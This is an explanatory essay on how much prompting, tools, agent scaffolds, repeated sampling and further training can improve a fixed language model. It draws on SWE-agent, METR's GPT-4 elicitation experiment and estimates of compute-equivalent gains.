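# How much scaffolding and elicitation can improve a fixed AI model

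## What is held fixed and what can change

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a short word or a piece of a longer one) at a time. What it has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection in the network. Building a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but the finished weights alone don't determine how well it does on a task. Its performance also depends on how the request is worded, which tools the model can use, how long it may work, how many tries it gets and how someone chooses among the results. A developer can also train the same model a little further. *Elicitation* is any effort to get a model to perform as well as it can. A *scaffold*, which many engineers call a *harness*, is the software around the model that gives it prompts, tools, memory and a loop in which to act.

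How much scaffolding and elicitation can improve an existing model matters most to people who test models for dangerous abilities. They see what a model did in their tests, with their scaffold, in the time they had, but other people may keep trying new methods on the same weights for years.

### One bug, several set-ups

*Pretraining* is the large initial training run, in which the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is the *pretrained model* (or "base model"), which contains a lot of knowledge but mostly just continues the text it receives. *Post-training* covers all training after that. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces answers and the training process rewards the good ones, based on human preferences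 or, for mathematics and code, an automatic check. Once the model is in use, every answer uses *inference compute*, the computation a model performs while it works on a task, usually counted in tokens. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and inference compute rather than from larger models alone. Reasoning systems, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, rely on both post-training and inference compute.

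*SWE-bench* (2023) is a benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, that measures how well a model fixes bugs in programs. It uses 2,294 real problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, the model gets the report and the code as it stood before the repair. The benchmark then runs tests that the model has not seen. Some fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed, and others check that nothing else broke. The best model of 2023, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the problems.

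In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo on 300 of these bugs in several set-ups, without changing its weights. In the simplest, a search program picked out files that looked relevant and the model wrote its repair in a single reply, without being able to run anything. It solved 8 of the 300 (2.67%). With a shell, the text console of a Linux computer, it could open files, reproduce the bug, run tests and read the error messages, and it solved 11%. The minimal scaffold for this kind of work, in which the model reasons, takes one action, reads the result and repeats, is called *ReAct*, and a model working in such a loop is an *agent*. The model solved 18% when it also had commands designed for a language model, including a viewer that shows 100 lines of a file at a time, a search that returns at most 50 hits, and an editor that rejects changes with syntax errors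 and reports the error. The average cost of a solved bug rose from 13 cents with a single reply to $1.46 with the shell and $1.67 with the new commands. The best current models solve far more than this older one, but the comparison is unusually clean because only the scaffold changed.

The number of tries matters too. Yang and colleagues ran their best set-up six times. Each run solved about 18% of the bugs, though not always the same ones, and together the six runs solved 32.67%. The usual measure is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts is correct. It counts a bug as solved even if nobody could tell which repair was correct. Picking out the correct repair requires a *verifier*, which is anything that judges whether an answer is right, such as a test suite, a proof checker or another model.

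*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) found that the gain from repeated attempts depends heavily on the verifier, the method used to pick out correct answers. With the benchmark's own tests as the verifier, 250 attempts per bug raised the share of bugs an open model fixed from 15.9% to 56%. On math word problems, where no such tests were available, going from 100 to 10,000 attempts raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer from 82.9% to 98.44%. But majority voting and learned graders mostly failed to select those correct answers, and the method that gained most from the extra attempts only improved from 40.50% to 41.41%.

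### The levers

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, use the term *post-training enhancement* for any technique, trained or untrained, that improves a model after pretraining. They sort these techniques into five kinds, and AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, has a similar list. With longer work counted as a lever of its own, the main ones are:

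- Prompting: changing the text the model receives, for instance by adding solved examples or a request to think step by step.
- Tools: letting the model run code, search the web or use a calculator.
- Agent loops: feeding the result of each action back to the model, sometimes with several copies that plan, act and criticise.
- Choosing among several answers: making many attempts and keeping one, by vote or with a verifier.
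- More tokens: raising the *token budget*, the largest number of tokens an agent may use on one attempt.
- Further training: changing the weights themselves, with new examples or with rewards for success.

The ways of improving performance overlap in practice. A loop uses more tokens than a single reply, and a good verifier may be a model that needed its own training.

### Two meanings of "fixed"

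A "fixed" model can mean two things. It can mean that the starting point is always the same pretrained model, which may then be trained further, so every method in the list is available. It can also mean *fixed weights*, where no further training is allowed and only the model's surroundings may change.

Which meaning is relevant depends on who has the model. A customer who reaches it through a company's website or programming interface mostly works with fixed weights. The developer's staff can train it, and so can anyone who steals the weights or downloads published ones. METR (2024), a research group that tests models for dangerous abilities, makes this point in its guidelines on elicitation. It adds that even where theft is not a worry, it is hard to set an upper limit on what clever prompting and tooling might do.

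An experiment by METR on versions of GPT-4 shows how much the measured improvement depends on what is held fixed. The test set had 195 fairly easy agent tasks, with a budget of 500,000 tokens per task. The pretrained GPT-4 in a basic scaffold succeeded on about 5%. OpenAI's post-training, up to the June 2023 version, raised this to 30% with nearly the same scaffold. METR then kept those weights and improved the scaffold with better prompts, more tools and a grader that chose among eight possible actions at every step. Success rose to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant. The gain is therefore about 33 points if only the pretrained model is held fixed, and 8 points (possibly none) if the post-trained weights are.

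METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the pretrained model, so its 5% is probably too low and the gain from post-training too high. The weights that proposed the actions stayed fixed, but the grader was a copy of GPT-4 that METR had trained further on 8,947 human ratings. Because the system as a whole had more training than before, all 8 points might not count as a fixed-weights gain under a strict definition.

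Published figures often mix the two meanings. Davidson and colleagues' survey groups chain-of-thought prompting, which needs no training, with Toolformer, a model trained to call a calculator and a search engine. That is reasonable for the survey's purpose, since further training typically cost under 1% of the original run, but a reader interested in fixed weights must first separate the methods that involve training from those that don't.

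The boundary also moves over time. In *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) describe how developers increasingly train planning, tool use, checking and error recovery into the weights, whereas programmers previously had to write them into the scaffold. If a recent model already checks its work unprompted, a scaffold that tells it to do so will add little. That small gain would not show that checking is useless, because post-training had already provided most of the benefit.

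### Baselines and saturation

A gain in percentage points is hard to interpret because it depends on the baseline, and a weak enough baseline will make nearly any scaffold look impressive. The bug example allows several correct figures for the gain. GPT-4 Turbo's 18% is 15 points above the single reply, or nearly seven times its score, but only 7 points above the plain shell, or 64% better. Yang and colleagues also give the advantage over the shell as 10.7 points, which fits a comparison with a shell agent that got no worked example in its prompt and solved only 7.33%.

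Then there is the shape of the scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) models a benchmark score as an S-curve:

score = σ(α(C − D)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise on that benchmark. When C equals D, the score is 50%. The curve is steep there and nearly flat close to 0% and 100%, so the same gain in capability raises a middling score more than a very low or very high one. For example, adding 1 to α(C − D) raises a score of 50% to 73%, but a score of 5% only to about 12.5% and a score of 90% only to 96%.

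In METR's result, post-training raised GPT-4's score by 25 points and the new surroundings raised it by 8, a ratio of about three to one. On the S-curve's own scale, the gains are about 2.1 and 0.36, a ratio of nearly six to one. The curve is a convenient simplification, and nobody has shown that a better scaffold affects a score just as a more capable model would. Still, the choice of scale can roughly double the ratio between two gains, so comparisons should not rely heavily on raw points. The choice of tasks also affects the gaps, because tasks that every version fails narrow them. METR included some families of tasks only after seeing an agent succeed on at least a few of them, and it warns that this may have inflated the differences.

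Benchmarks can saturate near the top of the scale. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) treats a benchmark as saturated when the leading models' scores are so close that the differences are within measurement error. This can happen below 100%. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug reports that engineers had checked by hand, rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that one of its models did not solve consistently. The tests or the problem description had serious flaws in 59.4% of them, so correct repairs could fail. The leading models could also recite parts of the official repairs from memory, which inflates scores.

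Scores on the recommended replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of its tasks are broken. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that scores 80.3% must also have passed broken tasks amounting to at least about a tenth of the benchmark. Tests that accept incomplete repairs could explain some of those passes. A scaffold tested with a model that scores this high, on a benchmark with this many broken tasks, has almost no room to show a gain.

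Davidson and colleagues try to avoid the problem of units by using the *compute-equivalent gain*, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to improve performance as much as the enhancement does.

### From a score to a ceiling

If a model passes a test, it can do the task at least sometimes with that help. A failure is weaker evidence, because the model may lack the ability or may just have run out of tokens. METR's guidelines call a failure "spurious" if a little more work would remove it, such as when a bug in the scaffold cuts off the instructions, the model refuses on ethical grounds, or the model submits an answer unchecked with plenty of budget left. They call a failure "real" if it has no obvious fix, such as wrong reasoning about a difficult technical concept. METR described this classification as informed guesswork that it had not yet tested.

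A score can also reflect the limits of the test. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, point out that if performance is still rising when the token budget runs out, the test has measured only part of what the model could reach under that set-up. A flat curve doesn't prove that the model has reached its limit either, since a time limit or a cap on the number of turns can flatten it. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, objects that published scores don't separate what the model can do from what its scaffold lets it do. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim that omits the elicitation used is really a claim about a testing configuration.

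The *elicitation gap* is the difference between a model's measured performance and what it could reach with better elicitation. Measuring this gap requires knowing the *ceiling*, the best performance a fixed model can reach within a given class of methods and a given budget, both of which must be stated. Without a budget, the ceiling is close to meaningless because, as Brown and colleagues note, any model that gives every possible text a nonzero probability will eventually produce the right answer to every question if it has unlimited attempts.

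Someone has to decide whether a model is safe to release before its ceiling is known, based on a test that the model failed. AISI warns that poor elicitation leads testers to underestimate what skilled or malicious users could get out of a model. The decision therefore includes a guess, even if unstated, about the gap between the test result and the ceiling.

On one view, a fixed model has a lot of capability that better scaffolding and elicitation could still bring out. Enhancements have been cheap, and researchers have kept finding new ones and combining them. Davidson and colleagues expected this to continue, so they proposed a safety buffer below the level of capability that would count as dangerous. The other view is that the remaining room for improvement is small and shrinking, because competent post-training, especially reinforcement learning on agent tasks, already brings out most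 of what is easy to reach. METR's GPT-4 experiment gave this view some early support. METR tentatively concluded that it is not easy to raise an agent's capability dramatically once its model has had good post-training, though it also expected substantial headroom to remain.

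## Estimates expressed as extra training compute

Davidson and colleagues based the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) on training compute, the total arithmetic in a training run, because scores generally rise as developers use more of it. Their December 2023 survey is the source of the claim that cheap enhancements improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. It covers techniques published between 2020 and 2023, mostly for GPT-3, PaLM and other models of that generation, so its figures are now out of date.

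### The conversion

Calculating a CEG takes four steps:

1. Measure the score p of a model with training compute C and no enhancement.
2. Measure the score p* of a model with the same training compute and the enhancement.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute with which an unenhanced model would reach p*.
4. Divide: CEG = C′/C.

All the models should be compute-optimal, meaning that their developers balanced model size and training data to reach a given score with the least possible training compute, but many in the survey were not.

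Toolformer has 6.7 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) and can call a calculator, a search engine, a calendar, a translator and a question-answering system. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates. Davidson and colleagues estimate that training took 1.5 × 10^22 arithmetic operations for Toolformer and 3.1 × 10^23 for GPT-3, about 20 times as many. Nobody trained a series of plain models to find the exact size that would match Toolformer, but its CEG on those tests should exceed 20 because it beat a model trained with about 20 times the compute.

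On question answering, the largest model it beat had only 7 times its training compute. On translation, it gained nothing even though it could call a translator, so its CEG is 1. The extra training used about 0.1% as much compute as the original run.

The other results vary just as much. These are some of the main ones, with the costs that the survey estimated:

| Enhancement | CEG | Extra training, as a share of the original run | Inference cost |
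|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | above 26 on one set of language tests, about 2 on some others | none | 5 to 50 times |
| Chain of thought | above 9 on several benchmarks | none | about 10 times |
| LATS agent | above 10 on a programming benchmark | none | about 80 times |
| Toolformer | from 1 to above 20 | 0.1% | unchanged |
| Verification (a trained verifier picks one of 100 answers) | above 26 on maths word problems | 0.05% | 200 times |
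| Cleaner training data plus majority voting | above 2,000 on two maths benchmarks, above 6 on two others | 10% | 16 to 64 times or more |
| InstructGPT (training on human examples and preferences) | above 3,900 on following instructions, nothing on many language benchmarks | 0.3% | unchanged |

Davidson and colleagues' web summary opens with an estimate of "5 to 20x" the training compute, but a few paragraphs later gives the typical range as 5 to 30x. The full paper estimates more than 5x for most techniques and more than 20x for many.

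Only the top three rows apply to someone who can't retrain the model, and all three multiply the compute needed for every answer. Drawing more samples can also replace a lot of training compute. AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, generated many candidate programs and chose among them. Its 300-million-parameter version with a million samples beat its 9-billion-parameter version with a thousand. The larger version used about 100 times as much training compute, so drawing a thousand times as many samples had a CEG of more than 100.

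### Lower bounds from other people's papers

Davidson and colleagues drew their estimates from existing papers rather than running experiments. In papers that introduced an enhancement, they looked for pairs in which a smaller model with the enhancement beat a larger model without it. The ratio of the two models' training compute is a lower bound on the enhancement's value in training compute, since the smaller model might also have beaten an even larger one. When a benchmark offered several such pairs, they usually kept the highest ratio.

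This is why the same few numbers recur in these estimates. Google trained PaLM in sizes of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters on the same amount of text, so the largest model took about 9 and 67 times as much training compute as the other two. For GPT-3, the step from roughly 6.7 billion to 175 billion parameters gives a ratio of 26. The estimate of "above 9" for chain of thought depends on which sizes Google trained, and other sizes could have produced a quite different bound.

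The comparison behind a lower bound can be unreliable. One such bound rests on GPT-3.5 with the LATS agent beating GPT-4 with a plain prompt on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. LATS tries several actions at each step, tests the resulting code, reflects on what went wrong and spends further effort on the most promising branches. OpenAI has not disclosed the training compute of either model, so the tenfold ratio between them is an outside estimate. GPT-4's unaided score is also uncertain. In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Lifland, Becker and Campos collected four published scores of 67%, 80%, 82% and 87%. GPT-3.5 with LATS scored 86.9%, which is above three of these but only about equal to the highest. If the highest score is the right one, the comparison does not support the bound. They also recounted the model calls and estimated that LATS uses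 about 168 times as much inference compute, double the survey's figure.

The two largest numbers in the table were inferred rather than observed directly. PaLM's CEG of more than 2,000 comes from extending a fitted line far beyond the largest model, since the family's sizes span only a factor of 67. InstructGPT's 3,900 comes from multiplying 30 by 130, because training on human examples improved on a good prompt by more than a 30-fold increase in size would, and reinforcement learning improved on that by more than a 130-fold increase would. The measure was how often human raters preferred the answers, which the reinforcement learning was meant to increase. But on three other benchmarks, the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which supports a CEG above 130 for those benchmarks.

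The choice of what to test can also bias the estimates upwards. Researchers tend to test a technique where it works well, and they have more reason to include a larger model in the comparison if the smaller model with the technique beats it. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They have little confidence in any single estimate and more in the overall pattern, but averaging many estimates doesn't help much if most of them are too high.

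### What a flat curve does to the number

For some enhancements, no convenient pair of models existed, or the authors wanted a point estimate instead of a bound. They then assumed that scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. If plain models gain s percentage points with every tenfold increase in compute, an enhancement that adds Δ points has

CEG = 10^(Δ/s)

Take s = 20, purely as an illustration. A gain of 8 points converts to 10^0.4, or about 2.5 times the compute, and a gain of 25 points to 10^1.25, or about 18 times. Those happen to be the gains that METR measured on GPT-4 for a better scaffold and for OpenAI's post-training. Nobody knows the true slope for METR's tasks, though, and the slope matters enormously:

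| Points gained by plain models per tenfold compute | CEG of 8 points | CEG of 25 points |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.5 | 18 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 316 |
| 5 | 40 | 100,000 |

The enhancement is equally good in every row, but extra training compute becomes less effective. As s approaches zero, the CEG goes to infinity, and at zero it is undefined.

One technique in the survey trained a verifier on human judgements of every reasoning step, whereas the older method used only the final answer. It added about 8 points on a mathematics benchmark where 200 times more training compute had added 20. Those 8 points are therefore equivalent to about 8 times more training compute (200^(8/20)), but only 2.5 times on the illustrative slope.

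Minerva, a version of PaLM with further training on cleaned scientific text, is a more extreme case. The fitted lines put the CEG of that training at 5 on GSM8K (school-level word problems) and 1,700 on MATH (competition problems). Adding majority voting raises these figures to 6 and 1,200,000. Davidson and colleagues call some of these implausibly high. The 1,200,000 is better read as a sign that making PaLM bigger had done little for its competition mathematics. Minerva did improve a great deal on PaLM, but no one knows what a PaLM with a million times the compute would score.

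An S-shaped curve is more realistic than a straight line, but it is flat near both ends. Lifland and colleagues fitted one to HumanEval scores. With their slope, a rise from 50% to 60% is worth about 2.2 times the training compute, while a rise from 89% to 99% is worth about 140 times. A few mislabelled problems near the top of a benchmark could therefore change a CEG greatly.

Newer conversions between other kinds of compute show the same sensitivity. The philosopher Toby Ord compared two charts that OpenAI published for its first reasoning model, o1. In one, 100 times more inference compute raised the score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%. In the other, 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. Ord treated the slope for reinforcement learning as half the slope for inference and concluded that it takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning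 to match 100 times more inference. Using the 33-point gain directly, without rounding the slope to half, gives about 4,300. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) calls the data thin and points to a training method that more than doubled the slope for reinforcement learning in smaller experiments. Doubling that slope in Ord's calculation would reduce the 10,000 to 100.

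Scaffolds pose a more basic difficulty. A bare model cannot run code, browse the web or keep files, so it scores zero on many agent tasks however much compute went into its training. Davidson and colleagues say that the CEG has no meaning in such cases, and they give none for several of the scaffolds they describe. LATS has one because HumanEval requires only a short piece of code, which a bare model can also write. The survey therefore contains very little about the long agent tasks where people now expect scaffolds to help most. A fairer test would compare two scaffolds on the same agent benchmark across a range of model sizes, but in 2023 hardly any such data existed.

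In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, Steven Byrnes says that reasoning, tools and training on human preferences matter a lot but can't really be quantified as efficiency. That seems right for a model that gains internet access, but too strong for chain of thought on a multiple-choice test, where a larger model without it could in principle get the same answers.

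### Better baselines, smaller gains

An appendix to the survey considerably weakens its figure for chain of thought. PaLM's 540-billion-parameter version was trained on too little text for its size, so it scored lower than its compute should have allowed, and a smaller model with a good prompt could beat it more easily. Davidson and colleagues therefore repeated the estimate with newer models of 52 and 175 billion parameters, which probably had a better balance of size and data.

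On seven of the eight benchmarks, the CEG was now between 1.2 and 2. On the eighth, a set of algebra problems, chain of thought raised the larger model's accuracy by more than 10 points, but the CEG was 0.05, which taken literally means that chain of thought is equivalent to cutting training compute by 95%. The figure was this low because the larger model had scored lower than the smaller one, so the fitted line sloped downwards.

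Part of the fall from "above 9" is due to the choice of tasks, since the newer set had less mathematics. Even so, a technique that looks like a ninefold increase in compute in one paper and a 1.5-fold increase in another has no single CEG. Its CEG depends on the task, model family and model size.

The gain from an enhancement can grow or shrink with model size. Chain of thought helped larger models more, and small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use tools at all. When the gain depends on size, its compute equivalent can be defined as either how much more training compute the plain model would need to match the enhanced one, or how much less the enhanced model would need to match the plain one, and the two answers will differ.

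*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, deals with this by making the CEG a function of compute, so each multiplier holds only at a stated scale. The paper studies network design. It found that the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as its predecessor at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Post-training may well behave similarly. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the results of 36 models after fine-tuning closely followed how well each had learned to predict text in pretraining, and that the level from which reinforcement learning starts also depended on this. A multiplier measured on a small pretrained model is therefore a poor guide to the multiplier for a large one.

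### Combining enhancements

If adding a calculator helps a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 20, and adding a verifier helps as much as multiplying it by 26, adding both almost certainly doesn't help as much as multiplying it by 520. The two figures come from different benchmarks, on which plain models improve with compute at different rates, so the multipliers aren't comparable. The enhancements may also fix the same mistakes. A verifier that rejects answers with arithmetic errors will find fewer of them once the model uses a calculator.

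Multiplying gains is valid when each one starts where the last ended, on the same benchmark, as with InstructGPT's two stages. AlphaCode's gains were also sequential. Adding six techniques one after another to a model with a billion parameters raised the share of solved problems from 6.7% to 12.2%, although three of the six slightly lowered the score. Together, the techniques had a CEG of about 6, well below what many single techniques in the survey appear to achieve.

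In a report for SaferAI, an AI risk assessment organisation, Lifland and colleagues set out to forecast how much a published or stolen model would improve as new enhancements accumulate. They limited themselves to methods that cost at most 10% as much as the original training and raise inference costs to at most 100 times the usual level, though they didn't apply these limits strictly.

They began by lowering many of the CEGs to fit an imaginary average task. They counted five kinds of task as most important, and a technique that helped with only one of them kept about a fifth of its CEG. WebGPT, a model trained to use a web browser, kept two fifths and went from 20 on question answering to 8 overall, because they thought that it helped mostly with question answering but not only with that. They then guessed how well each technique combines with earlier ones of its type. Finally, they sorted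 the five types from the largest total to the smallest and combined them:

total CEG = C₀ × C₁^M × C₂^(M²) × C₃^(M³) × C₄^(M⁴)

With M = 1 the totals for each type multiply together, and with M = 0 only the best type counts. The estimate uses M = 0.6, a value chosen largely by judgement, which makes the combined total grow about tenfold per year. With M = 0.3 the growth is about fourfold, and with M = 0.8 about fortyfold.

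The guess about M matters even more for the level than for the trend. The last totals in their table are 169 for data, 161 for choosing among answers, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolding and 16 for tools. Put into the formula, these give about 1,200 with M = 0.3, about 45,000 with M = 0.6 and about 2.4 million with M = 0.8. (The 169 looks like a slip, since the total for data jumps from 30 to 134 at a technique that by their own rule should add nothing. Correcting it lowers all three results without closing the gap.)

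Only one measurement in the document bears directly on how enhancements combine. It uses HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from several documents. By the straight-line conversion, ReAct alone was worth about 4 times the compute and LATS alone about 400 times, so the two together would be worth about 1,600 times if their gains were independent. The measured figure was about 1,850 times, which means only that gains of 9 and 39 points added up to 49. Lifland and colleagues had expected the two to overlap heavily and took the result as a reason to raise M. They also warn that HotpotQA may benefit unusually from scaffolds.

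Lifland and colleagues consider it practically impossible for any set of enhancements to make GPT-2, a model from 2019, as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming, which would cap its CEG on that task below 10,000. Growth of tenfold a year would reach that cap within four years, so growth must eventually slow, at least for that model and task. Their data couldn't show when, because new enhancements usually arrive together with new models. They concluded that the field needed experiments applying many combinations of enhancements to one fixed model, and that future work should mostly track raw performance instead of CEG. They present their document as context for those experiments and say it contains "a lot of" guesswork, so it is most useful for the questions it raises.

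### Reasoning models

The most important later estimate concerns reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (Anson Ho and Arden Berg, August 2025) estimates how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, which was probably built from it. Ho and Berg fitted an S-curve of benchmark scores against pretraining compute for OpenAI's ordinary models, found the compute at which the curve reaches o1's score, and divided it by GPT-4o's compute. On a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, the ratio was about 9. Across several pairs of models and three science and mathematics benchmarks, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100, centred around 10. The additional training that produced the reasoning models probably used less than 20% of the original compute.

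This falls well within the old range, but much of the gain comes from longer answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 Anthropic model, can work with or without extended thinking on the same weights, which allowed Epoch AI to separate the effect of training from that of longer thinking. The two contributed about equally, so if the total gain is a factor of 10, each is worth a factor of roughly 3. The gain from longer thinking is strictly a fixed-weights gain, and the model produced 10 to 20 times as many tokens to get it.

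The estimate depends on guesses about which model was built on which. OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet may differ from its predecessor in more than reasoning. Other changes also coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds a one-off jump for reasoning models and then a trend two to three times as fast as before, but notes that heavier reinforcement learning and more inference compute arrived within the same few months.

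The gain was broader than the gains from the tricks of 2022. Only about 10% of the benchmarks Ho and Berg checked showed essentially no improvement, including a test of guessing where a photograph was taken. But benchmarks tend to use tasks whose answers are easy to check, and this kind of training works best on such tasks.

### Does "5 to 20 times" still hold?

Hardly anyone has tried to update the range. In February 2026, Ho surveyed the estimates again in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and found three for post-training: the 2023 survey, the tenfold gain for reasoning models, and a figure of 3 times per year from Anthropic, which calls it informal and gives no reasoning for it. Ho thinks there is too little public data on post-training compute to establish a trend. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a running list of the group's work with entries up to September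 2026, has no newer estimate of this kind.

Forecasts use such numbers despite the lack of evidence. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) multiplies Anthropic's estimate of 3 by the growth in hardware and training efficiency to get an effective increase of more than 30 times per year, though it notes that nearly all the enhancements researchers had studied dated from 2022 and 2023. Estimates of overall progress are no more stable. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets 60 times per year with a weighted average and 16 with the median from the same dataset.

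The estimate of "5 to 20 times" is defensible, though probably somewhat high, for the techniques of 2020 to 2023 when used with models of that period on tasks that suited them. It also fits reasoning models, if their much longer answers are acceptable. Very little evidence supports it for a new scaffold around a current model.

*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) compared voting, self-correction, debate and other ways of combining several answers on two reasoning benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, the harder knowledge test, the largest gain over chain of thought was 7.1 points, using 20 times the inference compute. With the illustrative slope of 20 points per tenfold increase in training compute, that gain is equivalent to about 2.3 times the training compute. It would be equivalent to 5 times only if a tenfold increase added no more than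 about 10 points, and nobody has measured the slope for these models.

The old method of pairing a small model with a large one has also become harder to use. In *Three Roles, One Model* (2026), a scaffold that used the same small model as agent, summariser and corrector roughly doubled the model's score on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in everyday apps. The scaffolded model, with 8 billion parameters, solved 8.9% of tasks, while a 33-billion-parameter model solved 7.1%. This roughly fourfold difference in size doesn't establish a CEG of at least 4, because the models come from different companies and generations, and training compute depends on the amount of training text as well as on model size. The smaller, newer model may even have had the larger training run, in which case the comparison gives no useful bound.

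The closest thing to a modern controlled estimate is *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which compares models instead of scaffolds and measures computing time for experiments instead of training compute. Each model designed machine-learning experiments while a separate, fixed agent wrote the code, and efficiency was measured by how much computing time the experiments needed to reach a given result. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). *TasteVal* found no evidence that splitting the work between two agents held the models back, compared with an ordinary single-agent scaffold. But with uncertainty this large, it would be hard to tell a scaffold that made a model 1.5 times as efficient from one that had no effect.

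## Gains from further training on the same pretrained model

A more direct way to measure the effect of post-training is to test one pretrained model on the same tasks before and after each improvement. In a March 2024 experiment with GPT-4, METR did this and found a large gain from OpenAI's post-training and a small, uncertain one from better scaffolding. The strength of this evidence depends on the details of the test.

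### GPT-4 before and after post-training

The 195 tasks came from 12 families and included solving programming puzzles, repairing faulty servers, building small web services, training an image classifier and attempting two very easy hacking exercises. But about 60% of the score came from questions and estimation problems, mostly from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, and GPQA, a set of hard science questions that the agent could research on the web. Each task had a budget of 500,000 tokens, which was intended to be at least ten times what an efficient solution needs. Success rates had levelled off by that point, so a shortage of tokens probably doesn't explain the failures.

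METR built four scaffolds of rising complexity:

- Basic: a short prompt, with Bash and Python as the only tools. The model writes its actions as plain text.
- Chat: the same tools, but using OpenAI's chat format and its built-in syntax for calling tools.
- All tools: further tools for structured reasoning, editing files, browsing and looking at images, with adjusted prompts and fewer ways for the agent to break.
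- All tools plus reward model: the same, with the trained grader choosing among eight actions at every step.

The experiment tested three versions of GPT-4 in the basic scaffold: the pretrained model (with a worked example of agent behaviour in its prompt), the first public release and the June 2023 update. It tested only the June version in the other three scaffolds. In the basic scaffold, the pretrained model scored 5% ± 2 and the June version 30% ± 6 (95% confidence intervals). The June version scored 38% ± 6 in the best scaffold. If the interval around this 8-point scaffolding gain includes zero, it also extends to about 16, so the experiment doesn't rule out a gain twice as large as the measured one.

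GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weaker model of the time, was tested in the same four scaffolds. In the best scaffold, replacing it with GPT-4 raised the score about as much as post-training had raised GPT-4's, a gain METR puts at 26 points. That implies the best-equipped GPT-3.5 agent scored roughly 12%, far below GPT-4 with a short prompt and two tools.

METR also tried AutoGPT, a well-known open-source agent, and a ReAct agent built with LangChain, a software library for building agents. Both did noticeably worse than the basic scaffold with the same model, even though the LangChain agent used the basic scaffold's code for cutting off long outputs and stopping commands that hang. Without that code, it did very poorly. METR did not test LATS, which has one of the higher compute-equivalent gains among scaffolds, because it needs several submissions with feedback on each and these tasks allowed only one.

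The hasty prompting of the pretrained model and the selection of tasks may both have made the gains look too large, but METR also lists reasons why its figures could be too low. OpenAI had probably trained GPT-4 for work much like these tasks, so dangerous abilities less related to that training might have more room for easy improvement. METR did not try some obvious techniques, such as training the agent on human demonstrations. It could also train GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public interface, which allows training on example answers but not on rewards, and which probably adjusts only a small part of the network.

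### Why training did more than scaffolding

A pretrained model continues text, while an agent has to produce valid commands step after step, react to errors and stop when the work is finished. Post-training can change the model's choice of every token, whereas a scaffold can only change the model's input and select from its outputs.

The order of the experiment also favoured training. METR never tested the pretrained model in the better scaffolds, so any improvement that either could have produced was counted as a gain from post-training. Choosing among eight candidate actions, for example, might have helped a model that often writes malformed commands. If METR had added the scaffolds before the training, the gains would probably have been split more evenly between the two, though nobody has run that experiment.

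Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on the mechanism in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. They compared Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open pretrained model, with a version trained further by reinforcement learning (RL) on mathematics. The training had raised accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3% on 120 problems from AIME, an American competition for strong school students. They then generated answers with the pretrained model, substituting the RL-trained model's token only where the two models' most likely next tokens differed, at about 4% of positions. This recovered 90.5% of the gain.

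Zhang and colleagues also tried to get the same benefit without consulting the trained model. Just making the pretrained model begin with "Alright", the trained model's habitual first word, recovered 35% of the gain. The trained model also writes "Wait" nearly six times per answer, often just before it checks something. But when a fixed rule inserted "Wait" at places where the trained model tends to write it, accuracy fell to 4.5%. A sampling method that favours whole answers to which the pretrained model already assigns high probability produced no gain on AIME. A prompt or a rule can copy the trained model's habits, but much of their value came from using them at the right moments, which depended on the trained weights.

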